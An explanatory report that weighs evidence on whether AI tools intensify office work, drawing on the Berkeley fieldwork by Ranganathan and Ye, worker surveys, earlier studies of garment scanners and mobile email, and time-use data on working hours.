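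The evidence on whether multitasking and interruptions cause mistakes is mixed. *Multitasking behaviors and provider outcomes in emergency department physicians* calls the link between multitasking and errors inconsistent, but cites Australian research that found one. Observers followed 28 emergency doctors as they prescribed medication, and the doctors' error rate was 2.8 times as high when they were interrupted and 1.9 times as high when they were multitasking. The figure for interruptions is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.2 to 6.5, and interruptions may also be most common when a department is busiest. By contrast, *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments in which interruptions did not measurably harm diagnosis. The results may differ because a prescription contains several details that are easy to get wrong. Checking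 AI-written code is probably more like prescribing in this respect, but these studies didn't test it.

### An illustration: the same office hours with fewer pauses

The table shows an invented day for one engineer, before and after AI. The engineer arrives at nine and leaves at half past five in both cases.

| Time | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:50 | Writes a new feature and rests for ten minutes in total while tests run | Writes the feature while one agent drafts an alternative, and uses the test runs to start a second agent on an old bug |
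| 10:50–11:00 | Gets a coffee | Checks both agents and sends each a prompt |
| 11:00–12:00 | Attends a meeting | Attends the meeting and answers two questions from an agent |
| 12:00–12:45 | Has lunch | Has lunch, but spends the first five minutes prompting and the last five reading the result |
| 12:45–3:30 | Finishes the feature | Compares the two versions, corrects the bug fix and starts a third task |
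| 3:30–3:40 | Takes a short walk | Reads an agent's work |
| 3:40–5:30 | Reviews colleagues' code | Reviews colleagues' code and breaks off several times to answer agents |
| 9:00 in the evening | Is off work | Spends five minutes on a prompt and its answer |

The engineer used to have 75 minutes of breaks and now has 35, all at lunch. Working time has grown about 10%, from seven and a quarter hours to eight, although only five of the extra 45 minutes fall outside office hours. After lunch the engineer works for nearly five hours without a break. The engineer also used to do one thing at a time and now keeps track of two or three.

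Common ways of measuring the working day would miss most of this. A record of when people enter and leave the office would show no change. A single evening prompt would lengthen the workday span, the measure ActivTrak used in the analysis that Tech Times UK reported, from eight and a half hours to just over twelve.

### Longer hours, denser hours and work within reach

Accounts of the Berkeley study often treat as one three changes that can happen separately. People may work more hours in total. They may fit more into each hour, with fewer pauses and more going on at once. And work may always be within reach, so they could do a little more at any moment and find it harder to stop thinking about it.

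The fieldwork best supports the claim that working hours became denser. Ye was in the office and could watch people run several agents or prompt before a meeting, and the interviews gave similar evidence. The evidence is weakest on how these days compare with earlier ones, because neither researcher has published a count of pauses or open tasks. People may also have lost the rest that easy work gave them. The psychotherapist Amy Morin told Quiroz-Gutierrez that dull, repetitive tasks give the brain a break, so a day can become more tiring when AI takes over those tasks, even if every break remains.

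There is also reasonable evidence that work was always within reach. Some interviewees felt less able to disconnect fully, and people are the best judges of whether they can switch off. Ranganathan and Ye write that the line between work and the rest of life "did not disappear, but it became easier to cross". Transformer's *AI power users can't stop grinding* quotes an extreme example from a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark set research agents to work before going on hikes, playing with a toddler and napping in the back of an Uber, and wrote that the "palpable sense of potential work" was gnawing. Few employees have as much reason to think about AI as Clark, but his example shows how available work can weigh on someone even when they aren't doing it.

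The claim that people worked longer hours has the weakest support. Ranganathan and Ye report that people extended work into more hours of the day, but someone who works for five minutes at nine in the evening does that while adding almost nothing to their total working time. Ye observed people at the office, not at home. Transformer and Moth both report that the researchers tracked internal communications, but neither gives any figures for evenings. One worker in the study, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, had expected AI to save time but said, "You just work the same amount or even more." By this account the worker's day did not get shorter, but it may not have got longer either.

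## How extra effort became expected, and whether workers chose it

When AI shortened a task, people at the company in the Berkeley study tended to start something else rather than stop earlier. Ye describes a cycle that can keep this going. AI lets people produce more, and others come to expect the higher output, which puts pressure on people to expand their work again. Ye told Counts that this can happen gradually because the extra effort often feels self-driven and even exciting at first, before it becomes standard performance.

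Ranganathan and Ye, quoted by the data and charts site FlowingData (2026), write that expectations for speed rose "through what became visible and normalized in everyday work", and not necessarily through explicit demands. A designer whose colleague brings a working prototype to a meeting, for example, may feel that a sketch is no longer enough. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that workers felt implicit pressure once they saw one another doing more.

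### Why nobody has to notice

Each form of intensification contributes to the cycle differently. Task expansion lets people produce more in a week, and colleagues can ask for the same again. Parallel work lets someone deliver several things in one afternoon, so others get used to that pace. Blurred boundaries hide part of the effort, because a manager can see that a document was ready on Monday morning but not that its author spent part of Sunday evening prompting an AI.

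Managers have good reason to credit AI with the whole increase in output, since nobody has complained and their company is paying for tools marketed as raising it. Fortune (2026) argues that speed quickly becomes the measure of performance because it is AI's most visible effect. Ye warned that organisations may struggle to tell real productivity gains from a pace people can't sustain.

Workers may also miss the change, probably because they compare a busy week with the week before, which was nearly as busy, rather than with a week before they had AI. They also see what their colleagues finish but not the lunch breaks they worked through to finish it. Someone who finds the new pace hard may conclude that everyone else is better at using AI.

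The higher output can then become part of the company's plans. If a team delivered more last quarter, its manager may promise customers the same amount next quarter, or decide not to ask for another engineer. After that, a worker who returns to the old pace falls short of the plan, even though nobody decided to raise the workload.

### A week that fills up again

Suppose an analyst completes ten four-hour tasks in a 40-hour week. AI cuts each task to three hours but adds 20 minutes of checking, so ten tasks now take 33 hours and 20 minutes. That leaves exactly enough time for two more. A thirteenth task would bring the week to 43 hours and 20 minutes.

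At twelve tasks, the analyst produces 20% more in the same hours. But if twelve becomes the norm and checking then takes longer, perhaps because the analyst has moved on to less familiar work, the analyst has to work longer hours to keep up. The table shows the analyst's weekly hours for different amounts of checking.

| Checking per task | Ten tasks | Twelve tasks | Thirteen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
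| 20 minutes | 33 h 20 min | 40 h | 43 h 20 min |
| 40 minutes | 36 h 40 min | 44 h | 47 h 40 min |
| 60 minutes | 40 h | 48 h | 52 h |

With an hour of checking, each task takes four hours again, so AI saves no time. The analyst would be back at the original 40-hour week if the norm were still ten tasks, but a norm of twelve makes it a 48-hour week. The analyst could also check less to get home on time. The hours would then look normal, but the quality of the work would probably suffer.

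Giving up AI wouldn't help either, because twelve tasks at the old speed also take 48 hours. Some workers seem to be in this position. In a ResumeTemplates.com survey, *3 in 10 Workers Say AI Has Increased Their Workload* (2026), 17% said keeping up with their current workload would be difficult without AI, and another 5% said it would be impossible. People also come to depend on tools that simply make them better at their jobs, so these answers don't prove that anyone is overworked.

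If better tools instead cut checking to ten minutes per task, twelve tasks take 38 hours, and the analyst has two spare hours until someone fills them with other work.

It also matters who checks the work. If an engineer checked the analyst's work, as engineers at the company in the Berkeley study often did for colleagues, the analyst could finish thirteen tasks in 39 hours, but the engineer would have four hours and 20 minutes of extra work. A manager who looked only at the analyst's week would see 30% more output in slightly less time and might reasonably ask why other people couldn't do the same.

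### Surveys on rising expectations

Ranganathan and Ye report on one company, but surveys suggest many workers elsewhere also face higher expectations. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* describes an October 2026 poll of 1,068 full-time US employees in computer-based jobs. Among those who used AI at work, 46% said they were expected to handle more after they started using it, and only 5% reported a decrease.

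Hubstaff, which commissioned the poll, sells software for tracking working time, so it has an interest in persuading employers that they need to know where their staff's time goes. This is a reason for caution about the poll's figures on saved time in particular, because such software helps employers find unused hours. It gives less reason to doubt the 46%, although Hubstaff did not weight the results to match the wider workforce. EconoTimes notes that the poll also can't show that AI caused the change in expectations. A worker might have given the same answer because their team had just lost staff.

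Hubstaff's chief executive, Jared Brown, said in response to the results that AI gives employees time back but that most organisations "aren't capturing it as capacity". He suggested that employers could use the findings to plan their capacity for 2027. An employer who followed this advice would be raising expectations to match what AI has made possible. This is the step in Ye's cycle that turns saved time into required output, except that the employer would be taking it deliberately.

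In the ResumeTemplates.com survey from February 2026, a lower share of respondents, 31%, said their workload had grown since their company introduced AI. Some said their employer now expected two to four times as much work as before. According to In Business' *Artificial Intelligence, Workload, and Productivity Expectations*, the survey covered 1,250 full-time US workers in corporate jobs. It asked about workload, while the October poll asked about expectations, which can rise before people do more work, so the two figures do not show an increase from 31% to 46%.

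Managers report the change too. According to Fortune, 54% of managers say AI has directly increased expectations at work. That figure doesn't separate those who raised expectations themselves from those who passed on demands from above.

*The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 415 software practitioners from open-source communities and compared those who used AI often or always with those who used it less. Among frequent users, 55.9% said they completed more work items, compared with 9.1% of the others. But 84.3% of frequent users said AI had not reduced the time they spent reviewing code. This resembles the analyst's position of completing more tasks without spending less time checking them.

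Higher expectations came up in answers to an open survey question, which 206 people completed, but the survey did not measure how many developers faced them. One respondent wrote of "a growing expectation to deliver more simply because these tools are available", and said that some non-technical colleagues saw AI as a "magic ball" that could solve everything. Another complained of management hype and misplaced expectations. These comments suggest that expectations can also rise before output does, if managers assume that AI has made everyone faster. Developers then have to produce more even if AI hasn't saved them any time.

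One result fits Ye's account less well. Among frequent users, 68.6% agreed that their workload was manageable, compared with 55.3% of those who used AI less. AI may not be the reason, since people with manageable workloads may have more time to learn new tools. A workload can also grow and still be manageable, especially for a group in which 82.2% had more than five years of experience. Even so, if higher expectations had already overwhelmed most heavy users, the gap should have been reversed. The cycle may be slow, or it may stop after one round at many companies.

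### The case that workers chose it

Ranganathan and Ye emphasise that people often expanded their work without anyone asking, and there is a good case that they did so by choice. Using AI was itself optional, and ITPro reports that people found it empowering to take on a wider range of work. A product manager who learns to build a small feature gains a skill and no longer has to wait for an engineer. It would be condescending to call this person a victim of pressure because their day looks too full to an outsider.

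The appeal of the work can also explain the extra effort. Willison (2026) describes conversations with people who were losing sleep because they couldn't resist building another feature with "just one more prompt". Managers don't need to ask for these features, and in some cases wouldn't want them. People have long stayed up late over hobbies for similar reasons, but a hobby doesn't usually change what an employer expects.

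Evidence from other workplaces also suggests that employers' orders matter less than one might think. At the company He and colleagues studied, output rose more with each developer's own adoption of AI than with the announcement of a target. In the Hubstaff poll, 39% of AI users said they used the time it saved to finish work earlier, while 26% said they used it for additional tasks. If employers claimed every saved hour, far fewer people could finish early. On this reading, many workers can choose how to use the time they save, and those in the Berkeley study chose to do more.

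### The case that they were under pressure

Critics answer that extra work isn't freely chosen just because nobody ordered it; that depends on what happens to someone who says no. An engineer who completes ten tasks while everyone else completes twelve has not broken any rule, but may look slow at the next performance review. The engineer can foresee this without a manager saying so.

Fear of losing one's job increases the risk. In Business reports that 40% of workers in the ResumeTemplates.com survey worried that AI could replace them within five years. Workers with that worry have a reason to show how much they can do with AI, whether or not they enjoy it. In the same survey, 21% of workers had to use AI, and another 39% said their employer expected it but did not require it. People in the second group could truthfully call their use of AI voluntary and still feel that they had little choice.

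Gizmodo takes a critical view of the Berkeley findings and compares productivity to a ratchet that turns only one way, because new work appears as soon as a tool brings some relief. It quotes an anonymous employee of the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, who wrote that the company had encouraged staff to handle a larger workload per person "by simply working harder and sometimes working longer for no additional compensation". This is one unhappy employee's account, and CrowdStrike isn't the firm Ranganathan and Ye studied. But it shows how the cycle could end, with employers openly demanding extra work that began as an experiment.

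The critics' best argument applies even without a harsh employer. Suppose ten colleagues each freely decide to complete one more task because they find it interesting. The average rises by one task, and each of them now has to do the extra task just to look ordinary. Although each choice was voluntary, together the decisions created a norm that nobody chose and nobody can undo alone, leaving everyone with fewer options.

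This argument depends on output affecting how people are judged. That seems likely in most offices, but neither researcher has documented it at the company in the Berkeley study, or reported layoffs or individual targets there. Two earlier studies are relevant because they examined people who increased their effort without being ordered to.

### Garment workers who raced against a screen

Before the AI study, Ranganathan had found workers making extra effort in a workplace that did not reward it. *A Numbers Game* (Ranganathan and Benson, 2020) describes a factory in India that makes men's suits. In late 2012, management installed electronic scanners on three of its twelve production lines. Workers scanned a tag on each garment before sewing their part, and a screen showed how many pieces they had finished and how their speed compared with a target. They still earned a fixed daily wage, and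 they knew that supervisors did not use the numbers to discipline anyone.

Many workers nevertheless began to treat the numbers as a game against themselves, which the researchers call auto-gamification. They aimed for 100% of the target, although one of the factory's engineers said the company expected only 80%. One worker described aiming for 81% the day after reaching 80%. This is a small version of Ye's cycle, with the higher expectation coming from the worker's own last result.

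Ranganathan and Benson compared lines with and without scanners using difference-in-differences, the method He and colleagues applied to pull requests. They measured productivity as a percentage of the standard pace. The scanners raised productivity by 8.1 percentage points on the trouser lines, but productivity fell by 9.4 points on the jacket line, where the work was more complex. The jacket figure is less certain because only one jacket line had scanners, but the pattern within the trouser lines was similar. Productivity there rose by about five points on simple operations and fell by about four on complex ones, although the rise narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

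The researchers attribute the difference to what the numbers didn't measure. Speed is a reasonable measure of sewing straight seams, so people who did that work enjoyed watching their numbers rise. Those who sewed jackets cared about wrinkles and fit, and some felt that the screen reduced them to a number.

The garment workers' extra effort began in a similar way to the Berkeley staff's. Nobody ordered it or paid for it, quick feedback made it appealing, and one worker spoke of "slipping into a game without even realizing it". The fieldwork began about a year and a half after the scanners arrived, so novelty alone doesn't explain the effort. The garment study supports the view that effort can rise for reasons other than pay or punishment.

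The comparison with the garment factory is limited. A garment worker could sew faster but couldn't take over someone else's operation, and a bell ended the working day at half past five. The garment workers also kept their numbers to themselves, while staff in the Berkeley study could see what their colleagues produced, so the factory provides no evidence of what happens when people start to measure themselves against one another. Most software work is also more like sewing jackets than trousers, so Ranganathan and Benson's results suggest that if a company responded to AI by counting completed tasks, its engineers might become less motivated and less productive.

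The jacket workers' experience also suggests that effort isn't always either free or forced. One of them said, "It is hard not to get sucked into the RFID countdown game," referring to the radio tags that the scanners read. This worker did not enjoy the game and felt more pressure because of it. No one had made the worker play, but it would be odd to call playing a choice.

### Professionals who carried their email everywhere

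Mobile email is a closer comparison, because its users were office professionals who could decide when to work. Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates (2013), in *The Autonomy Paradox*, found that devices such as the BlackBerry gave these professionals flexibility, peace of mind and control over their communication in the short term. But using the devices also raised everyone's expectations of how available people should be, which made it harder to disconnect. The professionals saw being able to work anywhere and at any time as a sign of their autonomy, but they ended up working everywhere and all the time, which reduced it.

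*Crackberries*, an earlier report by the same researchers, helps explain why the professionals didn't stop. The researchers conducted 69 interviews, mostly at a small venture capital firm and a law firm with 270 lawyers, and also spoke to some of the professionals' spouses. Users associated the devices with less stress and more control over their work. They expected others to read their messages within hours and felt growing pressure to be available themselves, but they saw this pressure as independent of their own use of the devices.

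Workers can easily mistake pressure they helped create for pressure from outside. A lawyer who answers a client at ten in the evening benefits at once because the matter is settled. The downside comes later and falls partly on colleagues, whose clients may start to expect the same. When the lawyer receives a similar late message, it looks like outside pressure. Something similar could happen when a product manager uses AI to finish a feature over the weekend, and then feels pressured because a designer has done the same.

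Kolb (2013), in a blog post about the research, quotes Mazmanian and colleagues as saying that professionals "rationalise their diminishing autonomy" by treating constant connection as indispensable to flexible and responsible work. If people at the company in the Berkeley study did the same, they would have been sincere in saying they wanted to do more, but that would not show whether they were under pressure.

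An evening email reaches another person, who may feel obliged to answer it. An evening prompt goes only to a machine, so colleagues learn of it only if they see the result. AI should therefore mainly change expectations about how much people produce, while mobile email changed expectations about how quickly they reply. AI should also put less pressure on others when people use it for private notes than when they use it to write code that colleagues have to review. Neither email study measured how much longer people worked, so the comparison helps explain how a norm can form but can't be used to estimate the size of AI's effect.

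### How to tell choice from pressure

Together, the garment and email studies suggest that the two sides may be describing different stages of the same process. Extra effort can begin without pressure and then create pressure once other people see the results. Ye's cycle includes both stages, starting with effort that feels self-driven and ending with expectations that push people to do more. The interviews from the Berkeley company are better evidence for the first stage than for the second, because people could explain why they had started to experiment, but nobody has published a record of what happened to those who didn't.

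The most direct test of whether workers chose the extra work would be a record of what happens to those who decline it. For a hypothetical analyst whose workload has grown from ten tasks a week, it would show whether she could return to ten without losing pay, interesting assignments or a good review. If people who decline extra work do as well over the next year as equally skilled colleagues who accept it, the choice is real. Bargaining power also matters, since someone who could easily find another job can refuse at less risk.

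A company could also run an experiment by letting only the immediate manager see how much each person completes on some randomly chosen teams, and leaving the figures visible to everyone on the others. If people on the manager-only teams took on less extra work, comparison with colleagues would probably explain much of the extra effort on the other teams. If they took on just as much, the appeal of the work itself or the manager's opinion would be a better explanation.

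Surveys could help by asking people whether they would do less if all their colleagues did less too, instead of whether they chose their workload. Someone who builds features for pleasure has little reason to say they would do less. If most people would welcome a common limit but wouldn't slow down alone, they are together maintaining a norm that few of them want.

Ye may already have some of the evidence, because the fieldwork went on long enough for people's reasons to change. If the same employees cited curiosity in the spring and keeping up with colleagues in the autumn, that would show voluntary effort turning into an obligation. The critics' case would be weaker if those employees were still citing curiosity in December.

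## The case that AI saves time and improves jobs

Many people who study AI at work, and many who sell it, are more optimistic than Ranganathan and Ye. They argue that AI shortens many people's work, that these people often keep part of the time they save, and that jobs with a wider range of tasks are often better.

### Time saved across a whole country

The best evidence of saved time comes from a national survey in South Korea. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025 and weighted their answers to match the workforce. Both work at the Bank of Korea, which funded the research and does not sell AI products.

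Suh and Oh asked respondents to choose their main tasks from a list and estimate how AI had changed the weekly hours each one took, rather than make a single guess at the total time saved. Among people who had used AI for work in the previous week, working time fell by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. These users made up 37% of workers, so the saving across the whole workforce was 1.4%. About half of the users saved almost nothing, while a small group saved more than 20% and a few needed more time than before.

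Suh and Oh also asked people to rate their current output, with their output before AI set at 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If people generally turned saved time into extra work, those who saved the most time should have reported the largest increases in output.

Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the time AI saved them as leisure during working hours. For example, if AI cuts a weekly report from five hours to four and nobody asks for anything else, an employee on a fixed salary can take a longer break or work at a gentler pace. The company still gets one report, so its output figures don't change, but the job has become easier, which is the reverse of work intensification. Suh and Oh don't count breaks and idle time as working time, so working time can fall without the workday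 getting shorter.

Two results support their explanation. The share of users' work time spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, and people who saved more time reported a larger rise in job satisfaction, even after allowing for changes in output. But 1.3 percentage points is about half an hour in a 40-hour week, so leisure seems to account for roughly a third of the time saved.

The near-zero correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose two people can each do a four-hour task in three hours with AI. One stops after three hours and reports a 25% time saving with no change in output. The other spends the fourth hour on the next task and reports no time saved and a third more output. AI helped both equally, but the second person would appear in the survey among those who saved nothing. Some of the Korean users who reported no savings may therefore have been working much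 like the staff in the Berkeley study. The users' estimates were probably also rough, which would push the correlation towards zero. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, which suggests that many were still learning the tools or found the question hard to answer.

### Surveys in the United States

Many American workers also report saving time. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 55% of workers in March 2026 had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work. The survey asked those who had used it in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed without it. The most common answer was one to two hours, at 31%, and another 30% chose three hours or more. A quarter said they saved less than an hour, 10% saved nothing and 3% needed extra time. A little under a quarter of all workers, including those who didn't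 use AI that week, saved an hour or more.

For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 20,275 workers that summer. A third of them used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% of workers who saved eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. In information and technology, 74% of workers saved at least an hour, compared with 20% in hospitality and services. The online sample was not random, although Lazer and colleagues weighted it to resemble the US population.

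### Figures from companies with an interest

Companies that sell AI products, or advice about them, tend to report larger savings. Zoom, which sells meeting software with AI features, commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 office workers. *Workers are using AI to sneak out for spin classes* (Royle, 2026) reports that 76% of those who used AI said it saved them at least half an hour a day, and 43% said an hour or more. Zoom's marketing chief, Kimberly Storin, said the savings came from the many small jobs that follow a meeting, such as writing up notes and chasing replies.

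The survey is less convincing about what people do with the time. Among AI users, 80% said they would spend it on a real break, but that is an intention, and three-quarters of respondents still ate lunch while working at their desks. Royle also quotes Mark Dixon, head of the office-space company IWG, who doubts a shorter working week is coming soon. Dixon argues that costs have risen and customers won't pay more, so companies have to get more out of their staff.

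BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) reports even larger savings. BCG is a consulting firm that advises companies on adopting AI. In its survey, 42% of non-managerial office workers who used AI several times a week or more said they saved at least a full day each week. In the Northeastern University survey by Lazer and colleagues, only about a fifth of monthly users said they saved that much. BCG's group used AI more often and worked mostly for larger companies, which may explain part of the gap.

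BCG and the Korean economists also disagree about whether unclaimed time is good. BCG warns that saved time "leaks out of the organization" unless companies track it and reinvest it. Suh and Oh count much the same slack as a benefit to workers. A company that followed BCG's advice might well produce more, but its staff would lose some of the time AI had freed for rest.

Senior people report the largest savings. In BCG's survey, 60% of leaders saved a day or more a week. *AI has cut daily working time* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 43% of UK directors said AI had shortened the working day, in a study by monday.com, which sells project management software. Most ordinary workers did not agree, according to *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026). Directors may really save more, since much of their work is reading and writing and they are freer to stop when they finish.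 They may also be generalising from their own experience, or defending money they have spent.

### Why faster tasks may not shorten the week

Most of these figures concern the time people save on work they do with AI. Whether their week gets shorter depends on what else changes:

net time saved in a week = time saved on existing tasks − time spent on new tasks − extra time spent on colleagues' AI-assisted work

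Suppose a marketing manager spends eight hours of a 40-hour week on reports, and AI cuts this by a quarter, even after counting the time spent checking its output. That saves two hours, or 5% of the week. The manager then spends an hour on a dashboard that nobody would have built before, and half an hour reading the longer reports that colleagues now send. The net saving is half an hour, or just over 1% of the week, although the manager can truthfully say that AI cuts the time spent on reports by a quarter.

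Time savings in the Korean study varied greatly between tasks. Problem-solving and data analysis took 11.8% less time with AI, but the average reduction across all the tasks Suh and Oh examined was 1.9%. Each user's best task typically accounted for about 70% of their total saving. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that workers saved time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work, and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* also reports that the benefits are mainly in individual tasks rather than wider workplace systems. Gallup found that 65% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI thought it had made them more productive, which could be true even if their working week had not changed.

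People may also report saving time they would never have spent. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software developers at Microsoft. One spent an hour automating some tedious updates and said this "saved me 80 hours of manual work". The developer added that those 80 hours would never have happened, because the updates weren't worth the effort. The company got updates it would otherwise have gone without, and the developer did an extra hour of work. The Census question could count such hours as savings too, because it asks how long people's present work would have taken without AI, and that work may include tasks they took on only because they had AI.

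Even on familiar tasks, people can misjudge their own speed. Choudhuri and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The experiment used tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show how fast developers work today. But better tools don't necessarily make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without them. Danish employment records and US time diaries track working hours more directly, so they are a better test of whether AI shortens the working week.

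### The argument from capability

Even if AI saves little time, it may improve people's jobs by letting them do more of what they want. A developer who understands only one part of a system has to wait for a specialist whenever a task touches another part. With AI, the developer may be able to finish the task alone, learn something along the way and see the result in use. The specialist is then free to do other work.

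Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) argues that as AI agents carry out more of the work, people have more room to direct it, make decisions and take responsibility for the result. In Microsoft's survey of 20,000 office workers in ten countries who used AI, 66% said AI let them spend more time on high-value work, and 58% said they were producing work they couldn't have produced a year earlier.

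Microsoft sells many of these tools, and the survey left out people who don't use AI, including those who had tried it and given up. Some of the 58% would have learned to do new things over the year even without AI. And 65% of respondents feared falling behind if they didn't use AI to adapt quickly, so a person can gain abilities and still feel under pressure.

In August 2026, Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers an open question about what they could now do at work because of AI that they couldn't do before. Of 331 responses, 45% described familiar work done faster, and 36.9% described work that had been out of reach or not worth the effort. Another 12.4% described new kinds of work that exist because of AI, such as directing agents. One developer had been limited to the parts of a system that users never see but could now work on all of it. Another had been "fully dependent" on colleagues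 for data analysis, and a third could now solve problems "without bothering my boss or my peers".

AI can also reduce the number of questions and requests that specialists receive, which complicates the Berkeley account of engineers overloaded with reviews. In Epoch AI's survey, 20% of workers said AI now handled at least one task that they or their team used to give to a co-worker or contractor. Neither study measured whether this saves specialists more time than the extra reviews take.

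The developers' answers can't show how common such gains are, because only 8.9% of the people Microsoft invited replied, several of the researchers work for the company, and the question prompted people to name something good. Still, the largest group mentioned only speed, which suggests that respondents weren't just giving the most impressive answer they could.

AI may also improve a job by taking over its dull parts. In Anthropic's study of its own employees, staff estimated that 44% of the work they did with Claude was work they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent AI users told Gallup they spent less time searching and writing, while most noticed no change in mental effort. In BCG's survey, 67% of regular users enjoyed their work more. But 41% of them also reported more mental strain, and 52%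 of all respondents said they spent more time reviewing and correcting AI output.

### Experiments on crossing role boundaries

Experiments give better evidence than surveys that AI itself helps people work outside their field. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. The participants spent a day developing ideas for real product problems. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

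Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI, both groups produced more balanced proposals. People working alone with AI produced proposals as good as those from pairs without it, and reported more positive emotions than people working alone without it. The groups with AI also took 12% to 16% less time, according to *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a One Useful Thing blog post about the experiment.

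This is strong evidence that AI can supply some of the knowledge a colleague from another department would bring. But participants only had to propose a product, not manufacture it. The AI-assisted proposals were also much longer, so managers might need more time to read them. A one-day experiment can't show whether people would use the time they saved to rest or to write another proposal.

*The GenAI Wall Effect* describes an experiment at a British financial technology firm in which marketing and technology specialists tried to do the work of the firm's web analysts. The researchers randomly chose who received AI support. AI removed the differences between the three groups when the task was to outline an article, as the researchers explain in Fortune (2026). But expertise still mattered when the task was to write the article, and those whose own field was furthest from the task gained little,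 according to Business Report's *The ‘AI wall’ is real, and it’s limiting what workers can do*.

The result fits the Berkeley study, in which engineers often had to finish code that colleagues had begun with AI. It also suggests that expanding a job works best when the new tasks are close to what the person already knows. Better AI should widen the range of tasks people can take on successfully, though they may respond by attempting even less familiar work.

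### What people may lose

People whose jobs broaden can still lose parts of the work they valued. Some engineers at Anthropic were excited to find that they cared more about results than about writing code. Others missed writing it, and one with 25 years of experience called the change "the end of an era". Several worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. Some senior engineers regretted that junior colleagues came to them less often, though one thought the juniors got better answers from Claude.

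*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) found similar effects among software engineers. When they programmed with AI, they tended to talk to colleagues less, reach deep focus less often and feel less in control of the code. More experienced engineers perceived larger differences, perhaps because they were losing more established ways of working.

Some of the new tasks may also be duller than the old ones. *Generative AI & Changing Work* (2025) reviewed 23 papers on how people use AI for job crafting, which means reshaping one's own job instead of waiting for a manager to redesign it. Reshaping jobs this way could shift work from abstract thinking towards more routine tasks and break roles into small pieces. Choudhuri and colleagues warn of "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge and lose the meaning they once found in it. They argue that developers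 can avoid this if their judgement improves as AI does. Developers need time to study and practise for that, and they will struggle to find it if every saved hour goes into another task.

### How both sides can be right

The Berkeley workers provide evidence for the optimists because they found their wider jobs empowering, though some felt stretched by their work as a whole. Surveys about whether AI helps with a task will therefore tend to produce more positive answers than interviews about someone's entire week.

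Workers also differ in how AI changes their tasks. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports on a March 2026 survey that asked about this. Among employed people who used AI at least as much for work as for private purposes, 27% said it had replaced some of their tasks, and most of these had taken on no new ones. More in line with the Berkeley account, 21% had started new tasks because of AI, and nearly half of them had lost none of their old ones. People who only lost tasks therefore slightly outnumbered those who only gained them. The survey suggests that task expansion is common but not the rule, though it counted changes in tasks, not hours.

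Whether saved time becomes leisure probably depends as much on the kind of work a company does as on the worker. Suh and Oh partly attribute the leisure they found to fixed output requirements. Someone who processes a set number of insurance claims has finished when the claims are done, while a software team nearly always has another feature to build. Anthropic's staff reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of task and producing considerably more. Some spent much longer on tasks with Claude, often because they had to clean up its code. Anthropic could not tell whether the time others saved went into more engineering, checking Claude's output or life outside work. The company in the Berkeley study is more like Anthropic than like the average Korean employer.

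Time savings may also shrink as AI becomes normal in a workplace. Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of workers at places where almost everyone used AI said their employer had expected more from them since it became available, compared with 25% at places where only a few people used it. This compares different workplaces at one point in time, and those with heavy AI use may include more technology companies with demanding managers. But the pattern is consistent with early users keeping the time they save until their employer learns how much faster the work has become.

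The Korean survey dates from mid-2025, when many users were still getting used to the tools. Suh and Oh expect that the time savings will raise productivity only if new incentives reward workers for producing more instead of saving time. If Korean employers introduce such incentives, workers could lose some of the leisure that now supports the optimists' case and be expected to produce more, as Ye describes.

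## Whether people who use AI work longer hours

The Berkeley study can't show whether people worked more hours in total. Other researchers have measured hours with time diaries, official records and software that logs computer activity, and their results conflict. American diaries suggest a large increase in hours in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish records show no change. ActivTrak, a monitoring-software company, has published evidence on both sides. The results differ partly because each method counts different things as work.

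### American diaries before and after ChatGPT

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a large increase in working hours. It uses the American Time Use Survey, in which a government interviewer takes each person through the previous day in 15-minute steps. The diaries include work at home and in the evening, which office records can miss. But each person describes only one day, which the researchers multiply by seven to get weekly hours. Someone who worked nine hours on Tuesday is therefore counted as working 63 hours that week, while someone who was interviewed about a Sunday off is counted as not working at all. These errors largely cancel out across thousands of people, but they make small changes hard to detect.

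The researchers ranked occupations by their exposure to generative AI, meaning how much it could help with their tasks. They then compared how working time changed in more and less exposed occupations between 2022 and 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Weekly working time rose by an additional 0.075 hours for each step up the 100-point ranking. An occupation at the 75th percentile is 50 steps above one at the 25th, so its weekly working time rose by 3.75 hours more. That difference is about 11% of the survey's average working week of 35.2 hours. Leisure fell by about the same number of hours.

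The increase in hours was larger in states where people had searched more for ChatGPT, which is consistent with AI causing it. The increase did not appear in occupations where people already averaged at least 45 hours a week, perhaps because they had little room to work more.

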